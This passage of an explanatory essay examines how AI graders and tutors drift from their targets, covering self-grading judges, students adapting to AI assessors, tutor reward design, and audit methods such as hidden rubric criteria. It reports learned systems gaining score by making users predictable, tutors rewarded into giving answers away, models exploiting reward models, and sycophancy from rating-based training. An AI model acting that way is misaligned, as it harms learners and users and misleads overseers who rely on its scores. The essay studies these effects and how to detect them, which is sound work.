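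An actual AI judge reads a rubric and writes out its reasons, so its scores won't simply equal its log-probabilities. None of the self-rewarding experiments above compared a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for equally good text from another source. That comparison is hard to make because it requires an independent measure of quality. The experiments show that self-grading can work for a few rounds despite any bias a judge has toward its own text, but they didn't measure that bias.

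### A tutor that gains from predictable pupils

In all the cases so far, the grader fits whatever data it receives, and nothing rewards it for changing its learners. But suppose a tutoring program is scored on how well it predicts its pupils' marks. It can improve its score by learning more about the pupils or by making them easier to predict. For example, it could set only exercises that they are nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail, or it could bore the erratic pupils until they leave. If a pupil has an even chance of passing, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.25. If the chance is 90% or 10%, the error is 0.09.

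*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. These shifts can be good. For example, a tutor might predict that a pupil will fail, then teach the pupil enough to pass. The tutor has done its job, but a score for accuracy penalizes it for the wrong prediction and rewards it for influencing pupils in ways that make its predictions come true.

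A second example from Perdomo's paper, about a biased coin, quantifies the incentive. In a version adapted to a tutor, 70% of strong pupils and 30% of weak ones would pass without any forecast. When pupils hear the forecast, their chance of passing changes by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%, rising for strong pupils and falling for weak ones.

| | Forecast for strong pupils | Strong pupils who pass | Weak pupils who pass | Average squared error |
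|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tutor | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal tutor | 83% | 77% | 23% | 0.1833 |

Repeated retraining leads to the stable tutor, whose forecasts are accurate. The tutor with the lowest error exaggerates its forecasts by six or seven points, but this pushes pupils towards certain success or certain failure, which lowers its error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Minimising performative risk directly, as Miller and colleagues recommend, would therefore make the weak pupils worse off in this example. That aim is sensible only if the loss measures something people want less of.

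Retraining doesn't find the exaggerated forecasts because it treats this year's pupils as fixed. In Krueger's terms, the incentive is present because influence would improve the score, but hidden because the learning algorithm behaves as if the incentive weren't there. The paper's main claim is that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the score.

The simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program trained only to maximize its score in the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always gave that result. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned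 to cooperate. They didn't have to plan ahead, because copies that happened to cooperate were already receiving points from their earlier cooperation when the selection came, so they survived.

The equivalent for tutors would be a company that runs 20 versions of its program and each term keeps the ones with the most accurate forecasts. Versions that had made their pupils predictable would tend to be kept, even if each version learned only from the current lesson. The same kind of result can also happen without selection between versions. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, run without a population, settled on cooperation in three runs out of five.

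They also simulated a news service that predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with programs that were right more than 60% of the time, so better predictors may be more likely to cause it.

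One remedy is to rotate the programs between environments, so each inherits the effects of another's choices. For tutors, that would mean swapping classes before each comparison. Rotation mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Only part of this argument has experimental support. The simple games show that the choice of training method can determine whether a program exploits its influence. The news simulation shows that selection can speed up a shift that the researchers had built into the simulated users. Neither involved real people, a language model or a tutor. The claim that a real tutoring program would make its pupils more predictable is inferred from the incentive. It is plausible if the company selects programs by their accuracy and the programs have enough influence over what pupils do, but these studies didn't measure either condition.

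The incentive may lie with the institution that runs the evaluation rather than in the software. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) treats that institution as an interested party, whose aims may differ from what society wants the evaluation to find out. Its example is a university that gives generous grades. Students are pleased with their marks and give their teachers better reviews, and alumni donate more. Neither the university nor its students have a reason to complain, although employers learn less from the grades. A tutoring company that keeps customers by reporting good progress would be in the same position, even if its grader had no stake in the result.

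## People taught and marked by AI

Unlike a language model in training, some people adapt to an AI grader before it has scored anything, by guessing what it rewards. Others revise a piece of work until its score rises. A learned evaluator can also influence people indirectly, through an AI tutor that developers trained on the evaluator's scores.

### Guessing what the grader wants

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) told people that either an AI or a person would assess them, then compared how they described themselves. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Goergen and colleagues call this the AI assessment effect.

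In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. On a 7-point scale, those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach to a task at 6.00 for analytical thinking, and those who expected a person rated theirs at 5.59. For intuition, the ratings were 4.20 and 4.82. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. A representative US sample of 1,166 people showed a smaller effect of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 62nd percentile. Among 278 freelancers who applied for a real job online, the effect was 0.25 standard deviations, though the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

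Exaggerating in an imaginary application has no consequences, so another study offered 1,789 people a chance to join a research pool. They ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The positions of the analytical traits add up to 10 if all four come first and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The effect was small, but it appeared when people had something to gain.

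People also adjust for human assessors, though less. In one study, the average analytical self-rating was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a person and 5.85 with an AI. Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants would get a job under AI assessment but not under human assessment if it required a rating above 6. Part of that 27% is probably chance, because people near a cut-off can land on either side of it when they answer the same questions twice. The figure also applies only if employers use these self-ratings to choose candidates.

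People were responding to their beliefs about the grader. In the college study, participants rated the AI's emphasis on analytical traits at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19, though they had no information about how either would judge them. These beliefs were easy to shift. The effect disappeared when participants first wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. It reversed when they wrote down why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and they then ranked the analytical traits lower than people who expected a human did.

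People adapt to what they think the test weights are. If they guess right, their scores rise and may become inflated. If they guess wrong, they get no benefit, and the assessor still gets a less accurate picture of them. A pupil who thinks the essay grader dislikes personal stories may cut a good one and do worse on both the test and the target it is meant to measure.

The studies recorded how people presented themselves on one or two occasions, but didn't test whether those people had become more analytical. They therefore don't establish de Bellis's claim in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see".

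Some evidence suggests that people change their actual work too. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. Half learned that ChatGPT would judge the captions and half that a graduate student would, using the same criteria. Each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. The workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94).

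Workers who expected ChatGPT to mark them wrote captions that were worse for a given length, by 12 to 20% of a standard deviation, whether PhD students or GPT-4o marked them. Their captions were also longer, which may have made up for some of the difference, so they weren't necessarily worse overall. These workers were about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by pasted text, but captions written with such help tended to be better, so this doesn't explain the lower quality. Employers may accept these effects to save money, since marking every caption cost $11.67 with the AI and $6,480 with three graduate students.

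### Revising until the score rises

Feedback removes much of the guesswork. In *eRevise+RF*, Liu, Litman and colleagues (2025) tested a program with 406 American pupils in grades 4 to 8. The pupils read an article, wrote an essay about its argument and revised the essay twice. The program counted how many of the article's main topics each draft used as evidence and how many specific examples the draft gave, then chose advice from messages written by experts. For one of the two articles, trained markers made the same counts by hand on all 516 drafts.

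| Measure | Counted by | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence topics | Software | 2.56 | 3.19 | 3.34 | 0.78 |
| Evidence topics | Markers | 2.20 | 2.79 | 2.93 | 0.73 |
| Specific examples | Software | 8.81 | 12.21 | 13.98 | 5.17 |
| Specific examples | Markers | 9.00 | 12.04 | 13.59 | 4.59 |

The software overstated the gain by about 7% on topics and 13% on examples, so nearly all of the improvement it counted was real. It gave too much credit for topics on every draft, but by a similar amount each time, so this hardly affected the gain.

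However, the markers counted the same two things as the software, so their figures can't show whether the essays argued any better. The software credits a topic when a run of eight words includes one close in meaning to a word on its list. The topics for this article were hospitals, malaria, farming and schools, so a pupil could get full credit for topics by typing those four words, even if they made no sense together. The markers' counts suggest that few pupils did anything like this. The pupils' drafts also grew from 293 words to 405, and no group revised without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having two more attempts.

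The pupils wrote all three drafts within a few days, so better essays don't necessarily mean they became better writers. *Revising with Humans and AI* compared classes of students learning English as a foreign language. Those who received AI feedback did better at revising their work, but those who received a teacher's feedback did better on a new piece of writing. Both tasks were stories, so even the teachers' advantage applies only to writing of the same kind.

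*From product scoring to online language processing*, which also studied second-language writers, compared AI feedback on the finished text with AI feedback on the writing process. It tracked the share of revisions that went beyond surface corrections. In the second training session, this share was 26.9% for writers given feedback on the text and 28.2% for those given feedback on the process. On a later transfer task, it fell further in the text group, to 20.3%, than in the process group, to 24.3%. This share does not measure how well they wrote.

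There is less research on this question than the popularity of such software would suggest. For *Automated feedback and writing*, Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (2023) searched for experiments on how automated feedback affects writing. Of the 4,462 entries they found, only 20 studies, with 2,828 participants in total, met their criteria.

Whether AI can mark essays accurately is a separate question. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark about 1,500 essays from Estonian trial exams. The models' marks mostly fell within the range of human marks. That range is fairly wide. In the real 2024 upper secondary exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two disagreed by more than 30%.

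But the trial exam had no consequences for pupils, some of whom wrote only a title or a poem, and people gave the official marks. The agreement may not last once pupils have a reason to write for an AI. Karjus and colleagues also cite studies in which language models rewarded fluent prose over deeper reasoning. Pupils could learn to exploit this weakness if such a model marked the exams that count. The researchers recommend keeping human markers responsible for the final score, as EU law in effect requires for exams of this kind.

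### Do students' essays grow alike?

Much of the evidence that AI makes student essays more alike comes from text that AI wrote. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. Rewriting removed 70 to 78% of the variance in how the essays held together from one part to the next.

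The essays became more varied in the number of perspectives they included. The effect on depth of argument depended on the instructions, and specific instructions increased variety. These findings apply to a set of essays in which every student hands in the AI's version. No student took part in the rewriting, so the findings don't show how students write afterwards. Another language model measured the features, and it may have detected some kinds of variety more readily than others.

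Inoshita and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays with a language model. Essays by different people were more alike when the model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. But the essays included the model's sentences, so their similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the people themselves had begun to write alike.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) comes closer to measuring a change in people. It gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could not use AI. About 69% of the students who could use AI did so, mostly to have ideas explained, and only 16% used it to draft text. Independent graders rated the ChatGPT group's essays higher. Those essays were about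 7% longer than the other group's and had shorter sentences and simpler words, but they were no more similar to one another than the other group's were.

A week later all the students wrote another essay without AI, and part of the change in style remained in their own writing, though the effect was small and the time short. ChatGPT wasn't grading the students, so they seem to have picked up the style from its explanations and suggestions rather than from a score.

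Feedback could also narrow students' writing less directly, through what it asks them to work on. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,021 comments that experienced teachers had written on student essays with comments by six language models. The teachers asked for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, in 48% of their comments, and the models did so in 73% of theirs. When asked for more variety, the models mostly changed their wording rather than the kind of work they requested. A student who followed the models' advice would spend more time on spelling and less on connecting ideas, which is another case of reallocation. This is still a prediction, because no students revised their essays using these comments.

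### Tutors trained on simulated pupils

A reward for teaching should depend on what pupils learn, but waiting for real pupils to learn is slow, so developers often use a simulated pupil instead. The AI tutor writes a reply, the simulated pupil responds, and an AI judge or a second prediction turns the exchange into a reward for reinforcement learning.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, review 88 studies of tutors built on language models. They describe one training method, by Scarlatos and colleagues, that combines a rating of the teaching with the predicted chance that the pupil will get the next question right. In a simplified form, the reward is

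$$R = q + \lambda\,p$$

where *q* is the rating of the teaching, *p* is the predicted chance of a right answer and λ sets how much that chance counts.

Suppose that telling the pupil the answer has a *q* of 0.2 and a *p* of 0.9, while a hint has a *q* of 0.8 and a *p* of 0.5. If λ is 1, the reward is 1.3 for the hint and 1.1 for the answer, so training favours hints. If λ is 2, the reward is 1.8 for the hint and 2.0 for the answer, so the tutor learns to give answers away. Simulations by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, also described in the review, showed this trade-off. Tutors that received more reward for immediate success gave away more solutions, while stricter teaching led to fewer problems solved in the short term.

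The simulated pupil is part of the grader here, so its faults become faults in the reward. A language model playing a confused beginner may already be able to produce the answer, and may act as if it understands after almost any explanation. Training with such pupils does little to teach a tutor to explain things well. Adak and colleagues cite comparisons in which simulated pupils differed from real ones in their mistakes and in how they learned. If the same model also judges the teaching, it may reward the tutor for a conversation that would have taught a real pupil nothing.

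Some developers are trying to improve the simulators. *PEARL* (2026) separates what a simulated pupil understands from what the pupil decides to do, because a real pupil may understand a hint and still ignore it. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulator of chess students and used it to reward a tutor. In a study with people, that tutor did better on all three measures than a tutor rewarded by GPT-5.4 playing the student. The developers present this as a proof of concept, and chess moves are much easier to check than the quality of an essay.

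Few of these tutors have been tested on whether they help people learn. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 15 trained a tutor's teaching strategy and 14 used simulated pupils. Only 10 measured learning in people, and one measured whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had more limited aims, such as building a better simulator. Still, most of the evidence that the tutors work comes from models.

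The best trial with real students had a good result. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot to help them. An algorithm also chose the difficulty of each practice problem for half of the students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

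The algorithm kept an estimate of each student's starting level, highest reachable level and speed of learning. It updated this estimate using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts at a problem and its ratings of the student's conversations with the chatbot. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted performance and gave the student the first problem in it. After the student finished that problem, the algorithm repeated the process.

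At the end of the course, the students took a written exam without AI. Those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move the median student to about the 56th percentile. External graders marked the exam, and its scores weren't used to choose the problems, so it works well as an audit measure. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or followed a different version of the programme. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

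The trial is good evidence that a learned evaluator can choose useful practice. The algorithm chose problems to raise the students' performance, so it had no incentive to make students predictable, as a tutor scored on its forecasts would. Chung and colleagues also didn't train the chatbot on these estimates, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a tutor learns what to say from a simulated pupil.

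### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

Practice scores would be a convenient reward for an AI tutor because they are available immediately. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school that shows these scores can be misleading. In the fall of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem.

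The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with safeguards in its instructions. For every problem, these included a correct solution, pupils' common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to them. The model was also instructed to give hints and not the answer.

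| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, compared with books and notes | +0.137 (48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with books and notes | +0.361 (127%) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by nearly half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and hardly changed exam scores. Its safeguards protected the pupils' learning but made practice scores even less informative about that learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on practice scores exceeded the effect on exam scores by 0.19 for GPT Base and 0.37 for GPT Tutor. A developer who looked only at practice scores would choose GPT Tutor, the less harmful of the two, but would wrongly believe that it had taught the pupils a great deal.

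The AI's wrong answers don't seem to explain the harm. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each problem ten times. But if its mistakes had misled pupils, they should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for logical errors, by far the most common kind, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that many of them had the AI solve the problems for them.

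Pupils with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Training a tutor on pupils' ratings would therefore be risky, as training on user ratings was for GPT-4o when it became sycophantic.

The Turkish experiment covered one school and used an old model, and the exam came straight after the practice. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect with ordinary ChatGPT. Undergraduates who had access to AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and 0.27 higher a week later. They were reading about a new topic, where an explanation helps, while the Turkish pupils were practising a method that they had to carry out themselves. Neither experiment tested a model trained to teach. The Turkish results still show that a reward based on aided work can rise while unaided skill falls.

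### When one model sets and marks the work

An AI system can write a task, simulate pupils to try it out and then mark the answers. That saves the cost of testing each question on real pupils, but one model may then be checking its own idea of what a beginner or an expert can do. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, propose a minimum requirement for such systems. If the model writes an answer at a chosen level of skill, its own marking should recover that level:

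$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}(r) \mid r \sim \text{generate}(x)\right] \approx x$$

Here *x* is the intended skill, from 0 to 1, and *r* is the answer the model writes to show that skill. If a model writes an essay meant to show a skill of 0.3 at answering objections and then marks it 0.5, either the essay is too good or the mark is too high. The district shouldn't rely on that model to sort pupils by this skill until it knows which.

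Lee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a programming course. They invented 150 students with different levels of skill in 24 areas, and had the model write each student's code and then mark it. The correlation between intended and marked skill was 0.698, so the marks accounted for about half of the variation in intended skill. They suggest requiring a correlation above 0.7 for detailed reports on a student's skills and above 0.4 for simple decisions, such as whether to set harder or easier tasks next.

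The correlations behind this average varied widely by skill. The correlation was 0.88 for checking a value before storing it, which leaves an obvious trace in the code, but close to zero for some program-design skills. An essay grader would probably show a similar split between, say, paragraphing and the quality of an argument.

The marks were also too high on average, by about 6 points out of 100. With a cut-off at 50, a student who deserved 45 would then get 51 and move on to harder tasks. When a skill was meant to be missing altogether, the model still gave it about 20 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the system would overrate weak students.

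But Lee and colleagues also found that the model struggled to write truly incompetent code. If the code was better than intended, the high marks may have been correct. Real beginners would write worse code and might get the low marks they deserved. Human markers could settle this by marking the same code. The test can also miss a fault if the model has the same wrong idea of a skill when it writes as when it marks. For this reason, Lee and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient.

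### No long-term studies

No study appears to have followed people for years under one learned grader while testing them on something else. The Taipei course lasted five months. Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week, and the American pupils wrote their three drafts in three to five days. Chung and colleagues examined the studies in a review of ChatGPT's effects on learning. Of the 44 that measured performance, 31 lasted eight weeks or less. A typical group had about 36 students.

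This is too short to rule out the kind of inflation found on school tests, which took up to two years to show in Kentucky. Pupils under an AI grader might adapt faster, because they can get a score on every draft and try again immediately. They might also adapt less, because pupils, unlike models in training, can ignore a grader. Adak and colleagues cite research showing that long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's widely used AI tutor, didn't automatically lead pupils to use it for much tutoring.

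## How to measure drift

A school district that adopts an AI grader can start collecting the missing long-term evidence in its first year if it knows which data to keep. Nobody can observe the target directly, so every measure of drift compares the grader's scores with something else, such as an audit, a stronger judge or the learner's earlier work. The table defines seven measures, where *s* is the grader's score, *a* is the audit score and Δ is the change since training began.

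| Sign of drift | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing share of the gain | $(\Delta s-\Delta a)/\Delta s$ | Scores and audit results on a common scale, before and after training |
| Diverging trends | $(\Delta s-\Delta a)/t$ | The same, at several points over a training time *t* |
| Overclaim fraction | $n_{\text{over}}/n$ | Two judges' verdicts on the same *n* criteria, to count those that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects |
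| Familiarity gap | $\Delta s_{\text{familiar}}-\Delta s_{\text{new}}$ | Results on familiar and new kinds of question, before and after |
| Replacement drop | $s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}}$ | The last score from the old test or judge and the first from its replacement |
| Lost variety | $1-V_t/V_0$ | Several answers to each prompt, then and now, and a measure *V* of how much they differ |
| Lost accuracy | $A_0-A_t$ | Outside readers' verdicts on early and current work, to find the share *A* that the grader gets right |

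Each of these can also appear when there is no drift, so the innocent explanations matter as much as the formulas.

### Gains that an audit doesn't confirm

In the essay example, the score rises by 0.8 and the target by 0.3, so an ideal audit would find 62.5% of the gain missing. For Kentucky's early reading gains, the missing share was 100%. The share exceeds 100% when the score rises but the target falls. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered exam scores by 0.054, so the missing share was 139%.

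The ratio is unreliable when the score has hardly moved. If the score rises by 0.05 and the audit by 0.04, the missing share is 20%. But if the audit gain has a margin of error of 0.05, the true share could be anything from −80% to 120%. For small gains, reporting the difference between the two gains, with its margin of error, is safer.

An audit with a lot of random error can make a real gain look smaller than it is. Researchers usually put two tests on a common scale by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores, and random error increases that standard deviation. Suppose only 64% of the variance in a short audit's scores reflects real differences between pupils. The audit then shows 80% of the true gain (the square root of 0.64), so a fifth of the gain seems to be missing even without any inflation. reardon and colleagues correct state test results for this effect.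 Critics of the school studies also raised differences in content and effort, which are harder to correct for.

A widening gap between the grader and the audit is a sign of drift, while a constant gap is not. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gap between the two judges widened by about 4 points per 100 steps. A score that rises while the audit falls is stronger evidence, because exaggeration by the judge alone can't cause it. Establishing a trend takes several measurements, since two can differ by chance. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation in a similar way.

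The overclaim fraction shows which criteria are responsible. At the end of Yang and colleagues' science run it was 43%, and disagreements in the other direction were at 0.1%. The difference between these two fractions always equals the difference between the judges' pass rates. Two judges with the same pass rate can therefore disagree often, in both directions, and someone who compares only pass rates won't notice.

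The overclaim fraction can also grow when all the improvement is real. Suppose the training judge makes no mistakes and the stronger judge wrongly rejects one in ten of the criteria an essay meets. If the learner goes from meeting 50% of the criteria to meeting 90%, the overclaim fraction rises from 5% to 9%. Dividing by the number of criteria the training judge passed, instead of by all of them, gives 10% both times, so that version is better for tracking a learner over time.

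### Other signs of drift

When the district in the 1991 experiment changed its test, its median third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year. Such a drop can occur just because the new test is harder or has more recent norms. A district that grades essays can check this by having the new grader mark early essays too, if it has kept them. Suppose the new grader gives the early essays 5 marks fewer than the old grader did, and the current essays 15 marks fewer. The new grader is stricter by 5 marks, and the other 10 are probably inflation, unless it penalizes the style that pupils have since adopted.

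A drop in variety mainly indicates that answers are narrowing, and the score can stay accurate while this happens. Some of the lost answers may be mistakes, so it helps to also measure variety among correct answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Engineers also have to keep sampling settings fixed, since a setting that favours likelier words reduces variety without any training.

Finding out whether a grader has become less accurate requires testing it on the learner's current work. Baldo and colleagues trained two reward models for counselling that were almost equally accurate on a stored test set, and learners exploited both. But accuracy on current work can also fall because the pieces being compared have become closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect grader agrees with a reader on only 73% of pairs of essays that differ by 1 point in quality. If pupils improve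 until their essays typically differ by 0.2 points, the figure falls to 55%. Agreement between two readers would also fall, from 61% to just over 50%, so a second reader's verdicts on the same pairs help to identify this problem.

### Hidden questions in a live test

Familiar questions are easier to prepare for than new ones, so a difference between the gains on each can reveal score inflation without a separate audit test. Kentucky's test reused some questions, which let Koretz and a colleague compare schools in 1998. In three of four mathematics comparisons, students at schools with larger gains tended to find new questions slightly harder relative to reused ones. The researchers found no such link in reading. Many of the new questions resembled old ones, so preparation for the old ones may have helped with both.

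Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose hiding audit questions inside the test that counts, because a separate audit test is often unavailable when researchers need one. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, and not every year. Its scale also differs from those of state tests, and pupils may not try as hard on it.

Some audit questions cover parts of the target that the test usually leaves out. Others cover the usual content in an unusual style. For example, if every test question about right-angled triangles uses a common Pythagorean triple, an audit question could have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. Koretz and Béguin suggest looking for such patterns by comparing several years of test papers and scoring rubrics, and by reading test-preparation books, which show what teachers are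 likely to have noticed.

It is hard to decide when to add audit questions. Suppose pupils answer 70% of ordinary questions and 60% of audit questions correctly in the first year, and 85% and 63% in the third. Scores rose 15 points on the ordinary questions and 3 on the audit questions, so the familiarity gap is 12 points. But in the first year nobody knows which patterns teachers will exploit, so audit questions written then may miss them. If the exam board waits until the third year, it can write better audit questions but has no baseline. It would have only the third-year scores, and the 22-point difference between them could come from inflation or just from harder audit questions.

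Score inflation undermines the standard method exam boards use to compare questions from different years. The boards repeat some questions, called linking questions, and assume their difficulty hasn't changed. If pupils do better on them, the boards conclude that pupils have learned more. When teachers have coached pupils on similar questions, this method builds the inflation into the scale, and new audit questions then appear harder than they are.

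Koretz and Béguin offer several ways round the problem. An exam board can try out several sets of audit questions in the first year and then rotate them, or combine an early set with a later one. It can also give the audit and linking questions to pupils in another state who don't face the test, but this is expensive, and those pupils may follow a different curriculum or make little effort on difficult questions. Even without a baseline, audit questions added late can show which schools have unusually large gaps, as long as nothing else makes the gap vary between schools.

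### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to try the method because researchers already knew that its mathematics scores were inflated. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years that included them. State officials publicly admitted that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

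In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report three trials in the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. In one, they put six audit questions into test papers the state was using to try out new material. In another, they hid up to four in each version of the live test. The third used questions the state itself had added on parts of its standards it had never tested.

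They had no baseline, so they compared pupils with one another. Teachers had the most reason to coach pupils who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. If the hidden audit questions could detect coaching, these pupils should have had the largest gap between their scores on ordinary and audit questions.

The method worked in the fourth grade. Koretz and colleagues considered seven of the eight comparisons reliable enough to use, and the gap was larger for borderline pupils in all seven. Part of this pattern could have another cause, since strong pupils may get both kinds of question right and weak pupils may get both wrong. Results for whole schools were less consistent, and the link with poverty was weaker.

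The seventh-grade audit questions were mostly no harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests they didn't work as audits. The researchers had changed as little as possible to avoid making the questions harder for irrelevant reasons, and they may have changed too little. In the eighth grade, the trial with the state's own new questions also failed. Koretz and colleagues suspect the state had made the whole test less predictable, so its new questions no longer stood out. A small familiarity gap can therefore mean the audit is poor or the test has improved.

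Noise was a problem throughout, because a difference between two scores is less reliable than either score. When the two scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{\tfrac12(r_1+r_2)-r_{12}}{1-r_{12}}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between them. Suppose the ordinary questions have a reliability of 0.9, a short set of audit questions has a reliability of 0.3, and the correlation is 0.5. The reliability of the difference between a pupil's two scores is then only 0.2, so four-fifths of the variation in that difference across pupils is due to chance. Averages over thousands of pupils can still show a pattern, but the difference is too unreliable for a teacher to judge a single pupil by it.

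The proposal drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Briggs (2010), in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, prefers experiments to audit items. An experiment could make a test count in some randomly chosen schools but not in others, and compare both groups on an audit. That would supply the missing baseline, but few states that test every pupil would agree to it. Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, discuss computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question according to the pupil's earlier answers. Such a test needs a large and varied pool of questions, which also makes it harder to coach for. Koretz and Béguin doubt that an entire test can be made unpredictable, because it would take too many new questions and make results hard to compare between years.

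They also foresaw a political obstacle. Everyone in the system benefits from larger gains, and hidden questions can only reduce those gains or leave them unchanged. They therefore think that using such questions will require a policy change or an independent body with no stake in higher scores.

### Hidden criteria in a rubric

A rubric can include audit items as extra criteria with a weight of zero. The judge marks them along with the rest, but they don't affect the reward. If an essay rubric rewards structure and grammar, these hidden criteria could ask whether the essay represents its sources fairly and answers the best objection to its argument. Suppose that during training the share of ordinary criteria the essays meet rises from 60% to 90%, and the share of hidden criteria rises from 55% to 60%. The familiarity gap is the 30-point gain minus the 5-point gain, or 25 points, which is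 five-sixths of the gain on the ordinary criteria.

The baseline is much easier to get for a model than for schools. Late in training, an engineer can look at what the model has started to do, write hidden criteria for that behavior, and apply them to answers from a saved copy of the original model. The district can also apply new criteria to old essays, but it can't give last year's pupils a new question, as the engineer can with the saved copy.

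Hidden criteria reveal reallocation, but a learner that has found a way to fool the judge may fool it on these criteria too. A stronger judge should therefore grade at least a sample of them.

Coaching calls for a different test, which changes the answer and keeps the criteria. An engineer removes something irrelevant from an essay, such as an opening quotation or praise of the essay itself, and records how many points the score loses. Let *x* be the original essay and *x*′ the edited one. The increase in the average loss since training began is

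$$\left[s(x)-s(x')\right]_{\text{now}}-\left[s(x)-s(x')\right]_{\text{start}}$$

If removing quotations lowered the score by 1 point on average at the start and now lowers it by 6, then 5 points of the current score come from the greater use of quotations. The test works only if the edit leaves the rest of the essay intact. The engineer also has to guess which feature to remove.

### Predicting the audit from the score

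Audits take more work than scores, so it would be useful to estimate an audit gain from a score gain. Reardon and colleagues do this for American states, estimating changes on NAEP, a national test, from changes on state tests. State tests cover nearly every pupil, so their averages contain little sampling error, but over two years they rise by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP. NAEP has no such bias by definition, since its true change is what the model is meant to estimate, but it tests only about 1,750 pupils for each state, grade and subject. The reliability of its two-year changes was 0.49 for 2009–2024 and 0.38 from 2015 on, so in the later period more than 60% of the variation in states' measured NAEP changes was noise.

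Let *x* be a state's reported gain and *y* the true change on NAEP, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ* over all states. The simplest useful prediction starts from the average NAEP change and adds a fraction *k* of the amount by which the state's reported gain beats the average:

$$\hat y=\bar y+k\,(x-\bar x)$$

The average squared error of this prediction is

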